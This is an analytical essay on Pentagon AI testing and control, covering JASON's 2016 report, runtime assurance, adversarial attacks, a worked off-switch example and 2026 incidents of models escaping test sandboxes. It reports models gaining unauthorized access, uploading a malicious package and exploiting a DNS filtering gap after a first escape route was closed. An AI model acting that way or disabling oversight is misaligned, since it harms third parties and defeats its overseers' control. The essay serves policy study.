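The members imagined a convoy in which a person drives the first truck and the others follow automatically. This would probably work on a highway. But a traffic light might change when half the trucks have passed, the driver might take a wrong turn and force the whole convoy to reverse, or a truck might get a flat tire. Each problem has an engineering solution, but there are a great many such problems, and the convoy has to cope with all of them.

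The report also contradicts itself on self-driving vehicles. The executive summary states that policy, more than technology, was holding back self-driving cars, but a later chapter warns that developing autonomous ground vehicles for the military would take "at least a decade of challenging work". The later chapter was closer to the truth. Driverless taxis began carrying paying passengers in several American cities only after years of further engineering. They operate in areas that their companies have selected and mapped, and a military convoy may not be able to limit itself to such areas.

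JASON also pointed out that an accuracy score counts all errors equally, although some are much worse than others. Developers can add training data to prevent a terrible mistake if they anticipate it, but commercial experience suggested that they often would not. Testers therefore had to look for surprises outside the expected conditions, and the Pentagon had to be able to change a system quickly after finding one.

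### Putting a supervisor around the network

Because neural networks were prone to error, JASON suggested using them in hybrid systems, where components that engineers could verify by established methods would supervise the network. It mentioned AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a well-known hybrid, but noted that its designers had combined methods for other reasons. AlphaGo uses networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a conventional search to explore what might follow.

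A later attack on a Go program was a good test of how much protection such a design gives. By 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained a program to attack KataGo, which combines networks and search in a similar way. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. It won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. KataGo's search followed the rules of the game perfectly, but it relied on the network to evaluate positions.

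The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a more cautious version of JASON's remedy, called "runtime assurance", in which a learned model runs alongside a less capable but more dependable one. A decision module chooses between them from moment to moment. It may check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change in the input would change the answer. The guidebook cites work on such modules from 1998, so its resemblance to JASON's proposal is weak evidence that JASON influenced it.

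The altered panda would probably pass the first three checks, because it looks like an ordinary photograph and "gibbon" is an ordinary answer. The last check might catch it, unless the attacker had looked for an alteration that passed that check too.

Runtime assurance also creates more to test. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testers have to confirm that the monitor recognizes in time when the learned system is unreliable, that control switches smoothly, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers must also consider fatigue and response time. The approach suits an aircraft whose backup controller only has to hold it steady better than it suits target recognition, where a simpler program that could reliably tell a troop carrier from a bus would make the network unnecessary.

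### How the argument has fared

Researchers have made progress on the panda problem. Networks trained on altered pictures are harder to fool. For some networks, researchers can also prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer for a given picture, and the Pentagon's testers may use such methods to calculate bounds on a model's worst errors. These proofs provide knowledge about a whole set of inputs, which JASON's word "unknowable" seems to rule out.

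The guarantees usually cover only small changes that can be defined mathematically, and no one has a mathematical definition that covers every way an enemy might hide a missile launcher under netting.

Language models, which produce text in response to written requests, have made attacks easier in one respect, because an attacker only has to type. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses meant to stop people from tricking these models into harmful answers or hijacking them with hidden instructions. They defeated most of the defenses in more than 90 percent of attempts. For most of the defenses, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more often because the researchers adapted them to each defense, as a military opponent would.

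Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has also advanced. JASON thought it impossible to understand exactly how a network works. Researchers can now find patterns inside language models that correspond to particular concepts, change a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening those patterns, and trace how it reaches some of its answers. These partial explanations can help a tester diagnose a known fault, but nobody can yet use them to certify that a large model has no other faults. The Pentagon's guidebook says only that explanation techniques can "sometimes" provide insight into failures.

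JASON's animal classifier had one job, and a tester could at least list the animals. Language models add a difficulty because people use them for tasks that their developers never trained them to do. The guidebook mentions that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs surprised its developers. Testers may therefore have to establish which tasks a model can be trusted with, as well as how well it performs a given task. In February 2025, the department described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

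A learned system's performance can vary greatly between tasks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that did not exist, the models invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, so these rates probably overstate the errors of the best models in use at the end of 2026. It also uses questions chosen to provoke mistakes. The wide range is more informative than any single figure, because it means that a good score on one task is a poor predictor of performance on the next.

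On balance, JASON was right that nobody would be able to describe a large network's behavior completely, but too pessimistic about how much could usefully be learned without a complete description. Its milder diagnosis, "immature," implied that time would solve the problem, but the models changed faster than the methods for testing them. By 2025 engineers had decent procedures for testing the image classifiers of 2017, but the Pentagon was adopting other kinds of models.

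### Justified confidence

The National Security Commission on AI's final report, published in March 2021, has a chapter on establishing "justified confidence" in AI systems, which addresses how officials can decide how much knowledge is enough when complete knowledge is out of reach. The commission argued that if systems often failed in unpredictable ways, leaders would not adopt them and operators would not use them. It called for more research on robustness, testing throughout a system's life, shared testing tools and ranges for the military, and technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

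"Justified confidence" is a better term than the "calibrated trust" of the Defense Science Board's 2016 study because it requires evidence that somebody else can examine. An operator's trust could match a machine's reliability by chance after a few lucky missions. The term also avoids the dispute over whether reliability is intrinsically hard, since a commander can be justified in using a network to sort supply requests without knowing how it would respond to every possible request.

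The term "justified" is weak because it sets no numerical threshold. Officials in a hurry can decide that modest evidence is enough, just as they can decide that a weapon needs little human judgment. The commission also presented reliability largely as a condition for adoption. This was shrewd because it gave people who wanted AI quickly a reason to pay for testing, but it left testers in a weak position if leaders were willing to adopt systems without the evidence.

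In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for the Department of the Air Force to appoint a senior official for AI testing. The official would report to the department's secretary and have the money and authority to change practice throughout the department. In 2022 the Air Force had made an operations commander its chief of AI testing in addition to his existing job, but the committee thought the changes it proposed were too large to manage without dedicated leadership.

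### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The military does two main kinds of testing. Developmental testers examine a system while engineers are building it, and operational testers find out whether troops can use it under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has written AI guidance for both, and much of it agrees with the fourth chapter of JASON's report.

The 2025 guidebook for developmental testers says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It exempts expert systems and other programs that follow human-written rules, which it describes as "just software". So the kind of AI that worried the Defense Science Board in 1984 no longer counts as a special problem for testers, although Parnas thought conventional software was hard to make reliable too.

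The guidebook states that testers cannot assume a learned model will behave smoothly between the cases they have tried, which is much the same point Parnas made about programs. Aircraft can also behave erratically, for instance near the speed of sound, but testers know from physics to expect trouble there. In most cases no theory predicts where a learned model's output will suddenly change. These changes may be scattered throughout the system's normal operating conditions, so statistical methods tend to make the system look more predictable than it is.

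Simple arithmetic shows why the guidebook calls for separate tests of average and worst-case performance. Suppose a network classifies 3,000 test images without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this reasoning applies only to images drawn at random from the same mix as the test, and an enemy may have found one alteration that fools the network every time. To find such alterations, testers have to attack the system themselves and use each result to choose the next attack. Software can automate the search if there is an acceptable simulation to run it in.

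The paper also takes up JASON's point that some errors matter more than others. Its example is a chemical weapons detector whose contractor earns more if the device catches a higher share of attacks. Training will then produce a detector that gives far too many false alarms, perhaps so many that troops cannot use it. Developers cannot decide on their own how many false alarms a unit will tolerate, so testers have to raise the question early.

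The rules for operational testers are stricter, but they leave out major types of AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, with both unfamiliar examples and examples like those used in training. It also instructs testers to consider that training a model several times on the same data may produce different models, which is close to JASON's observation about parameters. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method behind image classifiers, and expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The department planned to add both once testing procedures had matured.

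Admitting that the procedures did not exist was honest, but when a component has no accepted test, engineers usually wait before relying on it.

### The test offices in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they are set by law. Kane and Chaudhry approve of removing many of the old barriers, but object that the department has not built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. They expect operators to stop trusting models whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

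They also describe how Central Command had already used Anthropic's language model Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran. It used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Testers may have examined this use under other rules, but the AI manual of December 2024 contained no procedures for testing it.

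Meanwhile, the office that wrote the manual, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. Congress has relied on it for more than four decades to oversee how the services test their weapons. The office was already struggling with AI. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies. Four months later, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require and cut its civilian staff to 30 positions. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), justifies this as a way to get the best systems to troops faster.

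The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes but concludes that they reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who follow individual programs said they had been given more work, some of it in unfamiliar fields, and thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

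| | Before the cut | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Positions for land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Positions for cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, by GAO's count. Even so, the load rose from about 3.0 programs per authorized civilian position before the staff cut to about 3.8 in January 2026. This ratio is crude because it includes administrative staff, leaves out military officers and contractors, and doesn't show how many of the programs involve AI. The services' own test agencies still carry out the tests, but fewer outsiders check whether the tests were good enough. Learned systems need that scrutiny more than most because a badly chosen test can make them look far better than they are.

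The Pentagon has sound reasons to change how it tests. A model that developers retrain every few months has no final version to test before delivery. The Defense Science Board (2024), asked to make testing faster and more efficient, recommended moving beyond a system organized around the stages of a purchase. The *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the reduced operational test office, also accepts that testing must keep pace with AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to propose an evaluation system under the name Mystic Depot. ExecutiveGov reported that it would test newly released models on military tasks and check whether people and machines working together do better than either alone. The system would provide much of what Kane and Chaudhry ask for if it can produce results within the 30 days.

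The presidential memorandum of June 2026 had four pillars, one of which was assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not name an office to do this work or direct any money to it.

The obvious candidate is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI but also leads the department's adoption of it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that this office had workforce problems of its own in carrying out Responsible AI, the department's program for trustworthy systems. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the developmental testers who wrote the guidebook and directs the studies of the new science advisory board. The operational test office is outside this chain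 of command and is therefore the main internal check on whether the models work. It has about half the civilian positions it had in May 2025.

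## General intelligence and machines with goals of their own

A system can pass every reliability test and still pursue an aim that its operators did not choose. Writers on AI usually call this loss of control, a term that covers several failures. Operators may not foresee what a system will do, may not notice while it happens, or may notice but be unable to correct it. In the worst case, the system works around their attempts to stop it.

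Whether AI could end humanity was already a public controversy when JASON began its AI study in 2016. In January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed an open letter about the benefits and pitfalls of AI. Hawking had also told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". JASON's sponsor cited the letter in the study's statement of work.

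### The sponsor's four questions

The Pentagon office that ordered the study wanted AGI. In its statement of work, the office wrote that robots performed reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but coped badly with the open, uncertain ones that mattered to the military. It argued that the Pentagon had to develop a science of general machine intelligence to build more versatile machines. The office then asked four questions, which JASON answered briefly in an appendix.

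| The sponsor's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs needed for a general ability to acquire knowledge? | "Generally speaking, no"; progress continued one domain at a time |
| Can machines reason, plan and solve problems in large, uncertain, open domains? | In some, such as city driving, but without any elements of general intelligence |
| Do scientists understand social thinking well enough to design systems that users will trust, and that represent users' goals and plans? | No on trust; "considerable potential" on goals and plans |
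| Can people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and verify them with enough built-in security and control? | Verification and validation were "at present, immature" |

The sponsor's last question was about having enough control "to ensure that these systems do what we want them to do". In its reply, JASON proposed controlling only engineering qualities. It said the Pentagon had a considerable opportunity to help make AI a true engineering discipline, in which verification, validation and the other "ilities" would be "appropriately controlled".

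### What "immature" kept and lost

The sponsor's wording had a precedent in the list of research priorities that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark to accompany the open letter. The list had four headings: verification, validity, security and control. The first two correspond to the engineers' verification and validation. Security concerns tampering, and control concerns what operators can still do if a running system turns out to have been built wrong. The sponsor's question touched on all four, but JASON's answer covered only verification and validation, and perhaps security, since "attackability" was on its list of "ilities".

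Framing the fear of wayward machines as an engineering problem helped because the Pentagon could fund research on verification, hire people to do it and measure their progress. Validation also covers much of the original worry, since a badly stated goal is a specification that does not meet the real need. A team that validated an agent thoroughly would check for unwanted ways the agent might reach its goal, as well as for wrong answers.

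But JASON's reply did not discuss what to do when verification has failed. A sponsor who hears that verification is immature should want to know what happens in the meantime to systems that nobody can verify, and whether people could correct or stop them. JASON also did not consider that a system's behavior might depend on the test itself. Ordinary verification assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, as a bridge does when engineers drive loaded trucks onto it. A capable agent may behave differently when its inputs look like an exercise than when they look real.

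Russell, who could have explained the problem, briefed JASON on July 6, 2016, in a talk called "Prospects for General Intelligence". The report gives only the talk's title, so it is unclear how much he said about control, and JASON made clear that its briefers were not responsible for its conclusions. But Russell had argued publicly that a machine told to optimize a few quantities will often push the ones nobody mentioned to extreme values. In June 2016 his research group had also posted a paper on machines that learn what a person wants by working alongside that person, which bears directly on the sponsor's question about users' goals. JASON described another of Russell's projects in detail, a program that picks out nuclear tests among the earthquakes recorded at 147 seismic stations.

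### Why JASON thought the danger was remote

JASON distinguished autonomy as the freedom to set goals, which AGI would have, from autonomy as rule-following. It placed all existing weapons in the second category. Its examples were the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that could land on a carrier; the Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned ship for tracking submarines; and a South Korean sentry robot that could ask a stranger for a password and shoot anyone who gave the wrong one. JASON considered these machines "not even a small step" toward the kind of autonomy AGI would have.

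JASON worried that the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons" would confuse the public about this. Officials have since chosen a more confusing term. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate.

JASON also argued from history that people had repeatedly mistaken success at a hard task for general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mostly by searching through moves very quickly. A New York Times article that year predicted that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", but AlphaGo won in 2016 without any breakthrough in general thinking. JASON expected the deep learning boom to affect AGI "only modestly",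 and saw no sign of a separate AGI revolution.

JASON wrote that the claimed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It thought the claims arose from dire predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it regarded as a small research area with more publicity than results. It recommended that the Pentagon spend modestly on AGI and give significant support to using AI to augment people.

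The history of chess and Go is good evidence that one impressive result does not imply general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that general ability was far away, because enough narrow successes might add up, without a breakthrough, to a machine that can do most tasks. JASON came close to saying this. It printed a street photograph in which a computer could identify the people, work out their poses and recognize that one was playing an accordion, but no computer could then discuss whether a passerby was about to put money in the musician's tip bag. JASON saw "no clear, bright line" between the two abilities, and thought deep learning might answer the tip bag question too if someone assembled a large enough record of human activities. Developers later trained language models on a very large written record of human activities, and those models can discuss such questions.

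### Whether harmful goals require human-like intent

JASON defined the worrying kind of machine as one with humanlike long-term goals and intent. It quoted the AI100 study panel, a group of prominent researchers, who wrote in 2016 that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so soon. That was true, but it would rule out danger only if a machine needed such intent to cause harm.

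JASON's own chapter on reinforcement learning suggests otherwise. In this method, a programmer gives the computer a score to maximize and a set of possible actions, then lets it experiment, usually in a simulation. Over time, the computer learns which actions raise the score. Google DeepMind had used the method on 49 Atari video games, and its program played about half of them better than people. The program found its own strategies for raising the score that the programmers had chosen.

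A strategy of this kind can lead a program to disable its off switch even if it has no wish to survive. For example, a program might earn 100 points for finishing a job and nothing if its operator stops it early, which happens in 20 percent of runs. It might also be able to disable the switch, losing 5 points for the time this takes.

Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 = 80 points on average

Disable the switch: 100 − 5 = 95 points

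A program that selects the higher score will disable the switch. Its developers can add a penalty for this, but the penalty works only if they catch the behavior often enough. With a penalty of 30 points and a probability *d* of detection, disabling the switch earns 95 − 30*d* on average, which is less than the 80 points for leaving it alone only if *d* is above one half. The numbers are invented, and most real systems don't do this calculation. Training strengthens whatever behavior has scored well, which can have the same effect.

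Researchers were already writing about these problems in 2016. Six days before JASON's first briefing, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which deals with side effects, loopholes in scoring and similar accidents, none of which depend on human-like machines. That December, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire, and it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

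In JASON's defense, the boat program could only steer a simulated boat, and the Atari program could only move a joystick. AlphaGo could not have interfered with its off switch, because its only possible actions were moves on a board. The argument about the switch applies to a system only if the system can affect the switch and its training or planning takes the switch into account. Almost nothing in 2016 met those conditions. The systems of the time were safe in this respect because they could do so little, not because they lacked intent, and that safety would shrink as developers gave them more tools.

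### From the 2021 commission to a law on AGI

The National Security Commission on AI was less dismissive four years later. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, lists more general AI among the frontiers of research, along with human-machine teamwork and better reasoning. Like JASON, the commission still judged AI by its resemblance to people, writing that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" fundamentally different from human abilities. But it also admitted that forecasting AI was difficult. JASON had made its forecast in 2016, when, according to the commission, few people would have predicted programs whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's.

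The definition of AI that Congress wrote into the commission's legal mandate had already moved away from human likeness. One part of it covers any software agent or robot that "achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, learning and acting, whether or not it has anything like human intent.

Congress took up AGI in 2025, a year after another of its advisory commissions had proposed a national program to build it. *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), a Senate bill of July 31, proposed a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. A revised version, with changes that matter for control, became law on December 18 as part of the annual defense authorization act (US Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025).

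| | Bill of July 2025 | Law of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Human override | Not mentioned | The committee must assess people's ability to override AI |
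| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The override clause is the part of the law that comes closest to addressing the sponsor's 2016 question, and it improves on JASON's answer because it allows for a commander needing to overrule a system already in use. Its requirements are modest, however. The committee has to assess this ability as part of a strategy for adopting AI, but adoption does not depend on the result. The clause permits "technical, policy, or other operational controls" as means of override, although a written policy cannot stop a program that is ignoring its instructions. Similarly, the guardrails have to preserve human decision making only "to the extent practical".

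Leaving AGI undefined also has drawbacks. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) borrowed IBM's definition, a system that can match or exceed people at any task. Lawfare pointed out the missing definition and offered a different one, AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. The committee might conclude that AGI is many years away under IBM's definition but coming soon under Lawfare's. But the lack of a definition may help the committee avoid JASON's mistake. Its duties extend to advanced systems in general, so it can study an agent that gets around restrictions without first deciding whether the agent counts as AGI.

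Under the law, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff leads the committee jointly with the deputy secretary of defense, and most of the other named members are senior officers and under secretaries. The secretary may add representatives of innovation centers, but the law does not require any independent scientists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, noted that Congress provided no staff or budget, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. The deadline for setting up the committee was April 1. They had found no public sign of it by June 30, but the Pentagon was not required to announce it. The unclassified part of the report must be public, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

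The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, is a member of the committee by law, but he did not mention it in his written statement to a House subcommittee in May (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the department had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. The two uses he described were searching the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, so many of these agents probably have little power to act.

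Members of Congress have mostly asked about China. In a March 3 letter, Senator Jim Banks suggested six subjects for the committee (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). They include whether AI that improves itself could give one side a lasting lead, but not how American commanders would keep control of such a system. An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2025) did use the phrase "loss of control", but it would have had the Pentagon assess China's efforts at preventing such a loss.

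In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Valerie Foushee (2026) later addressed the American side directly. She proposed that the Pentagon review the risk of systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight" and stop buying or using any that had shown they could. The proposal covers controllability much more fully than JASON or section 1535 does. But the ban might be too broad to work, because it would include models that could resist shutdown after "reasonably foreseeable" modification, and someone could probably modify most capable agents to do that. The threshold for an advanced system, 10²³ training operations, is low enough to include GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

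### Models that left their test environments

The question became practical in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

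Anthropic published a fuller assessment on September 9 and added a fourth case. In these tests, models running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions had to attack computer systems. They were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, attributed all four incidents to the same error by an outside testing partner. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases and commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

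The false instructions explain much of the behavior, but similar behavior occurred without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model also took a series of unauthorized actions in that test.

Detection was slow. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, missed the fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Four cases in 141,000 is about 1 in 35,000, but the rate among models that really had a connection may be much higher, since it is unclear how many did. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that two of the victims had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

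OpenAI paused training twice. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A second pause followed an escape on September 20. A research model working on an information-search task failed to reach a search engine directly, then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact a public chatbot. According to 北京商报, monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company resumed training on October 1 without live internet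 access. It decided not to restart the run that had produced the escape.

Neither of JASON's two meanings of autonomy fits these models. They had not chosen independent goals, since people had told the Claude models to break into computers and the OpenAI model to find information. They were not following a set of rules either. The OpenAI model did something its developers had tried to block, and its training already penalized such escapes. The problem was how the models pursued their assigned goals, which JASON's distinction does not cover.

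The incidents also show why it helps to break loss of control into parts. Neither company predicted its incidents. OpenAI noticed within minutes, while Anthropic discovered its cases only by reviewing old transcripts. OpenAI was able to end the run, and neither company reported a model that escaped permanently. These were failures of containment during tests, well short of the catastrophe Hawking had described. They still differed from ordinary software faults, because a model searched for a second way out after the first was closed.

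### How JASON's judgment holds up

JASON's answer about verification, that it was "immature," has aged best and is still a fair summary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

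The best defense of the rest is that JASON was describing the systems of 2016 and mostly said so. It wrote that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI and that the field was not "currently" advancing fast. The invention behind modern language models came in 2017, after the report. Even Tegmark, who had helped write the research priorities for the open letter, told Motherboard in *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* that he agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. Another expert in the article thought AGI was as impossible as digging a tunnel to the moon, so JASON's view was fairly moderate. The sponsor also hoped to build general intelligence, and if JASON had called it imminent, the Pentagon might have been persuaded to spend heavily on speeding it up.

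The strongest criticism is of JASON's step from "unlikely soon" to "at best uninformed". JASON attributed the second view to most computer scientists, but its main authority, the AI100 panel, had said only that AI was no imminent threat and had considered the period to 2030. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The survey came out after JASON's report, and its figure is rough because most of the researchers approached did not reply. Still, researchers can consider a disaster improbable without considering the worry uninformed. The Motherboard headline presented a judgment about timing as reassurance about the risk itself.

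JASON also should have made separate recommendations for research on building AGI and research on controlling capable agents. A panel could sensibly have advised little of the first and much more of the second, but JASON treated control as a question about AGI and so gave it the same low priority. The Pentagon's position has since changed, though hardly toward caution. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what people intend. JASON had considered misaligned machines too remote to deserve much money, whereas Hegseth treats them as a present risk worth taking.

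JASON told the Pentagon to keep track of the fastest-moving areas of AI but did not say which developments should make it reconsider. It could have suggested doing so once a single model could do many kinds of work, or once an agent had found its own way around a restriction. Either would have been easy to recognize, and an official with such a list could have looked again without waiting for Congress to ask.

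## Falling behind a rival as the main risk

Hegseth accepted imperfect alignment in exchange for speed, relying on an argument that advisory panels and commissions had been developing since 2016. They argued that the main danger of AI is that a rival will get ahead, so any delay is itself a risk. Testers then have to justify the time they take, a burden that the Defense Science Board's skeptics in 1984 had placed on enthusiasts who wanted to move fast. Officials had already used a version of the argument in the early 1980s, when the rival was Japan.

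### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, with software that would work out what a user wanted and then do it. American officials were soon worried. According to a record of an interagency meeting in the CIA's files (CIA, 1983), a White House science official wanted to know by February 7, among other things, how a successful Japanese machine would affect each agency.

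Joshua Lederberg's task force was starting work for the Defense Science Board at the time. In his covering letter, Lederberg called the Japanese effort "closely related" but noted that the members were not charged to study "the important issues raised by that international competition", so the task force did not assess how far Japan had got.

Congress listened instead to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had built the expert system DENDRAL with Lederberg. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in a technology Americans had invented. Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the agencies that could respond. Other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little". But in April 1983 a senior congressional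 aide complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat, and urged him to spend substantially more than he was requesting.

Cooper did not believe in the Japanese threat. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of the DARPA program, he and Robert Kahn visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper cited the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had made the trip to collect material for the argument. The executive summary of DARPA's published plan does not mention Japan. Cooper made that argument privately to legislators.

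Cooper's private assessment was correct. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that the Fifth Generation project was ending after spending $400 million and falling short of many of its goals (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The computer industry had moved in a different direction, and the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone. The United States had funded Strategic Computing partly to keep up with the Japanese project.

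Salisbury traces much of the alarm to causes outside computing, including Japan's success in trade and the American recession. But the officials who knew most about the rival were seeking funding, and they let Congress keep believing a claim they thought was false.

### The 2016 warning about adversaries' autonomy

The Defense Science Board (2016) examined what rivals might do. In the memo introducing its study of autonomy, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen wrote that the Pentagon had to take "immediate action" to speed up its own use of autonomy while preparing to counter an adversary's use of it.

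The group's main evidence was that anyone could buy the technology. It found a small drone on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba for $400, with satellite navigation, automatic flight control and a thermal sensor. The seller claimed it could carry a kilogram for 18 minutes. China was also testing a more expensive vehicle, the Haiyan, an unmanned submarine that could travel 1,000 kilometers and stay at sea for 30 days. The group expected enemies to send swarms of cheap vehicles to overwhelm American sensors and use up the supply of interceptors. It also thought many adversaries would probably have looser policies on lethal autonomy, so planners should not expect a "mirror image" of American practice.

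The group wanted the Pentagon to avoid repeating with autonomy the mistake it had made in cyberwarfare and electronic warfare. The Pentagon had known for years that other countries could attack its computers and radios, but it had put most of its effort into offensive cyber tools and neglected to harden its own systems, which it was now spending large sums to patch.

As a defense, the group recommended that the deputy secretary set up a community of specialists to build copies of enemy systems as test targets, with a permanent red team to play the adversary. It also recommended that intelligence agencies give foreign autonomous systems a higher priority and that opposing forces use such systems in training exercises. The group pointed out that autonomy also creates weaknesses for whoever uses it. A defender might trick a machine by exploiting its rules, overload the processors in a swarm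 or disrupt the supply of parts.

This was useful advice, and the war in Ukraine has since shown that the board was right to pay attention to cheap drones. However, the cyber example supports a narrower conclusion than "immediate action" on everything. The Pentagon's expensive mistake had been to field systems without protecting them. It could repeat that mistake by rushing autonomous systems into service, so the example is a reason to test them thoroughly before relying on them.

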